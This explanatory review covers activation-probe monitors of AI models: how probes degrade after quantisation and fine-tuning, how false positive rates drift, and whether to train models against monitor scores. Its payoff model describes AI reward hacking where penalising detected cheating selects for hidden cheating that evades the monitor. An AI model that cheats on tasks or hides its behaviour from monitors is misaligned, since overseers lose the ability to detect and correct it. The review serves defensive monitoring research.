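In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open-weight models, then updated the models in 12 ways and reused the probes unchanged. The updates included quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and fine-tuning with adapters.

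| Update | Tests | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, adapters kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning, adapters merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning a quantised model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detected personal information, but in only 8% for probes that separated dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar. Newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the drop, which suggests that the information usually survived. In a separate test, mapping the new activations back to the old ones, which needs no labels, fixed all 111 cases that needed repair.

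These results concern ranking, but an update can also shift the scores relative to the old cut-off. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set cut-offs to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with an updated one. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1% to 15%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so a company that checked only AUROC would have missed these changes in the false positive rate.

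Mapping the activations back didn't reliably fix this. With one kind of map, the false positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. Resetting the cut-off on stored harmless prompts worked better and restored the intended rate in all nine tests in the study's first phase. This takes no new labels, so a company can do it after every update, including quantisation, provided it protects the stored prompts from tampering. The company still needs labelled harmful prompts to check recall. After fine-tuning or a new version, it should also repeat the steering tests and the search for the best layer and probe.

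Neither study changed the number of loops or denoising steps. Ouro's written reasoning became harder to monitor on some tasks when the model made eight passes instead of four with the same weights, so designers should treat a change in either number like a new version of the model. A cut-off chosen for one number of passes or steps can also produce too many false alarms at a higher number. If a monitor flags a token when any pass looks suspicious, and each pass has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it flags 3.9% of harmless tokens with four passes and 7.7% with eight. In a diffusion model, a monitor that counts uncertain steps could count about four times as many in 48 steps as in 12.

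### Whether to train on a monitor's score

A developer with a good monitor could also penalise the model during training whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) argues for studying this. Some goals are easier to specify from a model's internals than from its behaviour, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons rather than only because someone is watching. All training also optimises an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and Nanda sees no basic reason to rule out measures that use internals.

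The main objection to training on a model's internals is that developers need some evidence that training hasn't shaped. A commenter on Nanda's post points out that developers who train only on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the internals, but if they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they may only have made it unreadable. This objection is stronger for latent-reasoning models, which have no written reasoning to check. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* favours research on such training, partly because human rewards seem to depend on what people believe as well as what they see, but accepts the case against using the straightforward version on language models.

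Hochberg shows with a simple model how a penalty can backfire. Cheating on a task earns a reward of 1 unless the monitor detects it. With *k* for the cost of cheating, *c* for the extra cost of hiding it, and *d* for the chance of detection, the payoffs are:

- open cheating: 1 − *d*(open) − *k*
- hidden cheating: 1 − *d*(hidden) − *c* − *k*

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, and that cheating reduces the reward by 0.05 and hiding it by another 0.05. The expected net reward is then 0.05 for open cheating and 0.60 for hidden cheating. Honest work gets no reward on an impossible task, so training favours hidden cheating unless the monitor catches more than 85% of it. Above that threshold, training favours open cheating, which is still rewarded slightly more than giving up. A model that switches from open to hidden cheating still cheats on every impossible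 task, but alarms fall from 90% of these tasks to 30%, which can look like progress.

Two other responses avoid this in Hochberg's model. Developers can repair the flaw that rewards cheating, or reward the AI for reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, the reward for reporting would have to exceed 0.60.

Experiments on training against probes are more encouraging than this model implies. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to lower a probe's score for harmfulness or dishonesty. With a fixed probe, the harmfulness penalty fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers, but behaviour improved when the researchers kept updating the probes during training. On a test of honesty under pressure, one model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with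 a group of them.

Nanda had expected repeated updating to make this training more effective, but also to leave a model that no probe could read. In this study, newly trained probes still worked about as well as on the original models, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. The fine-tuning runs were short, and the new probes were tested on the same kind of data as the probes used in training, so the results don't settle Nanda's worry about much stronger training pressure. The harmfulness training also had odd side effects. The models almost never refused outright, many replies were garbled, and one model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas.

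Companies that train large models now would be safer using a monitor to find and repair flawed tasks, as Goodfire proposes for reward hacking, than putting the monitor's score in the reward, which risks selecting for concealment. OpenAI sees the same risk, so it leaves the rewards of flagged samples unchanged. It also keeps those samples in training, since removing them would be another form of selection.

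Developers should keep at least one monitor out of training, including the choice between versions of a model. If they keep trying fixes until that monitor stops raising alarms, they select for models that escape it. This monitor should also have different weaknesses from the training monitor. Suppose it catches 90% of open cheating and 80% of hidden cheating. In the example above, its alarm rate would fall only from 90% to 80%, while the training monitor's fell to 30%. The developer could tell from the gap that the cheating had become harder to see.
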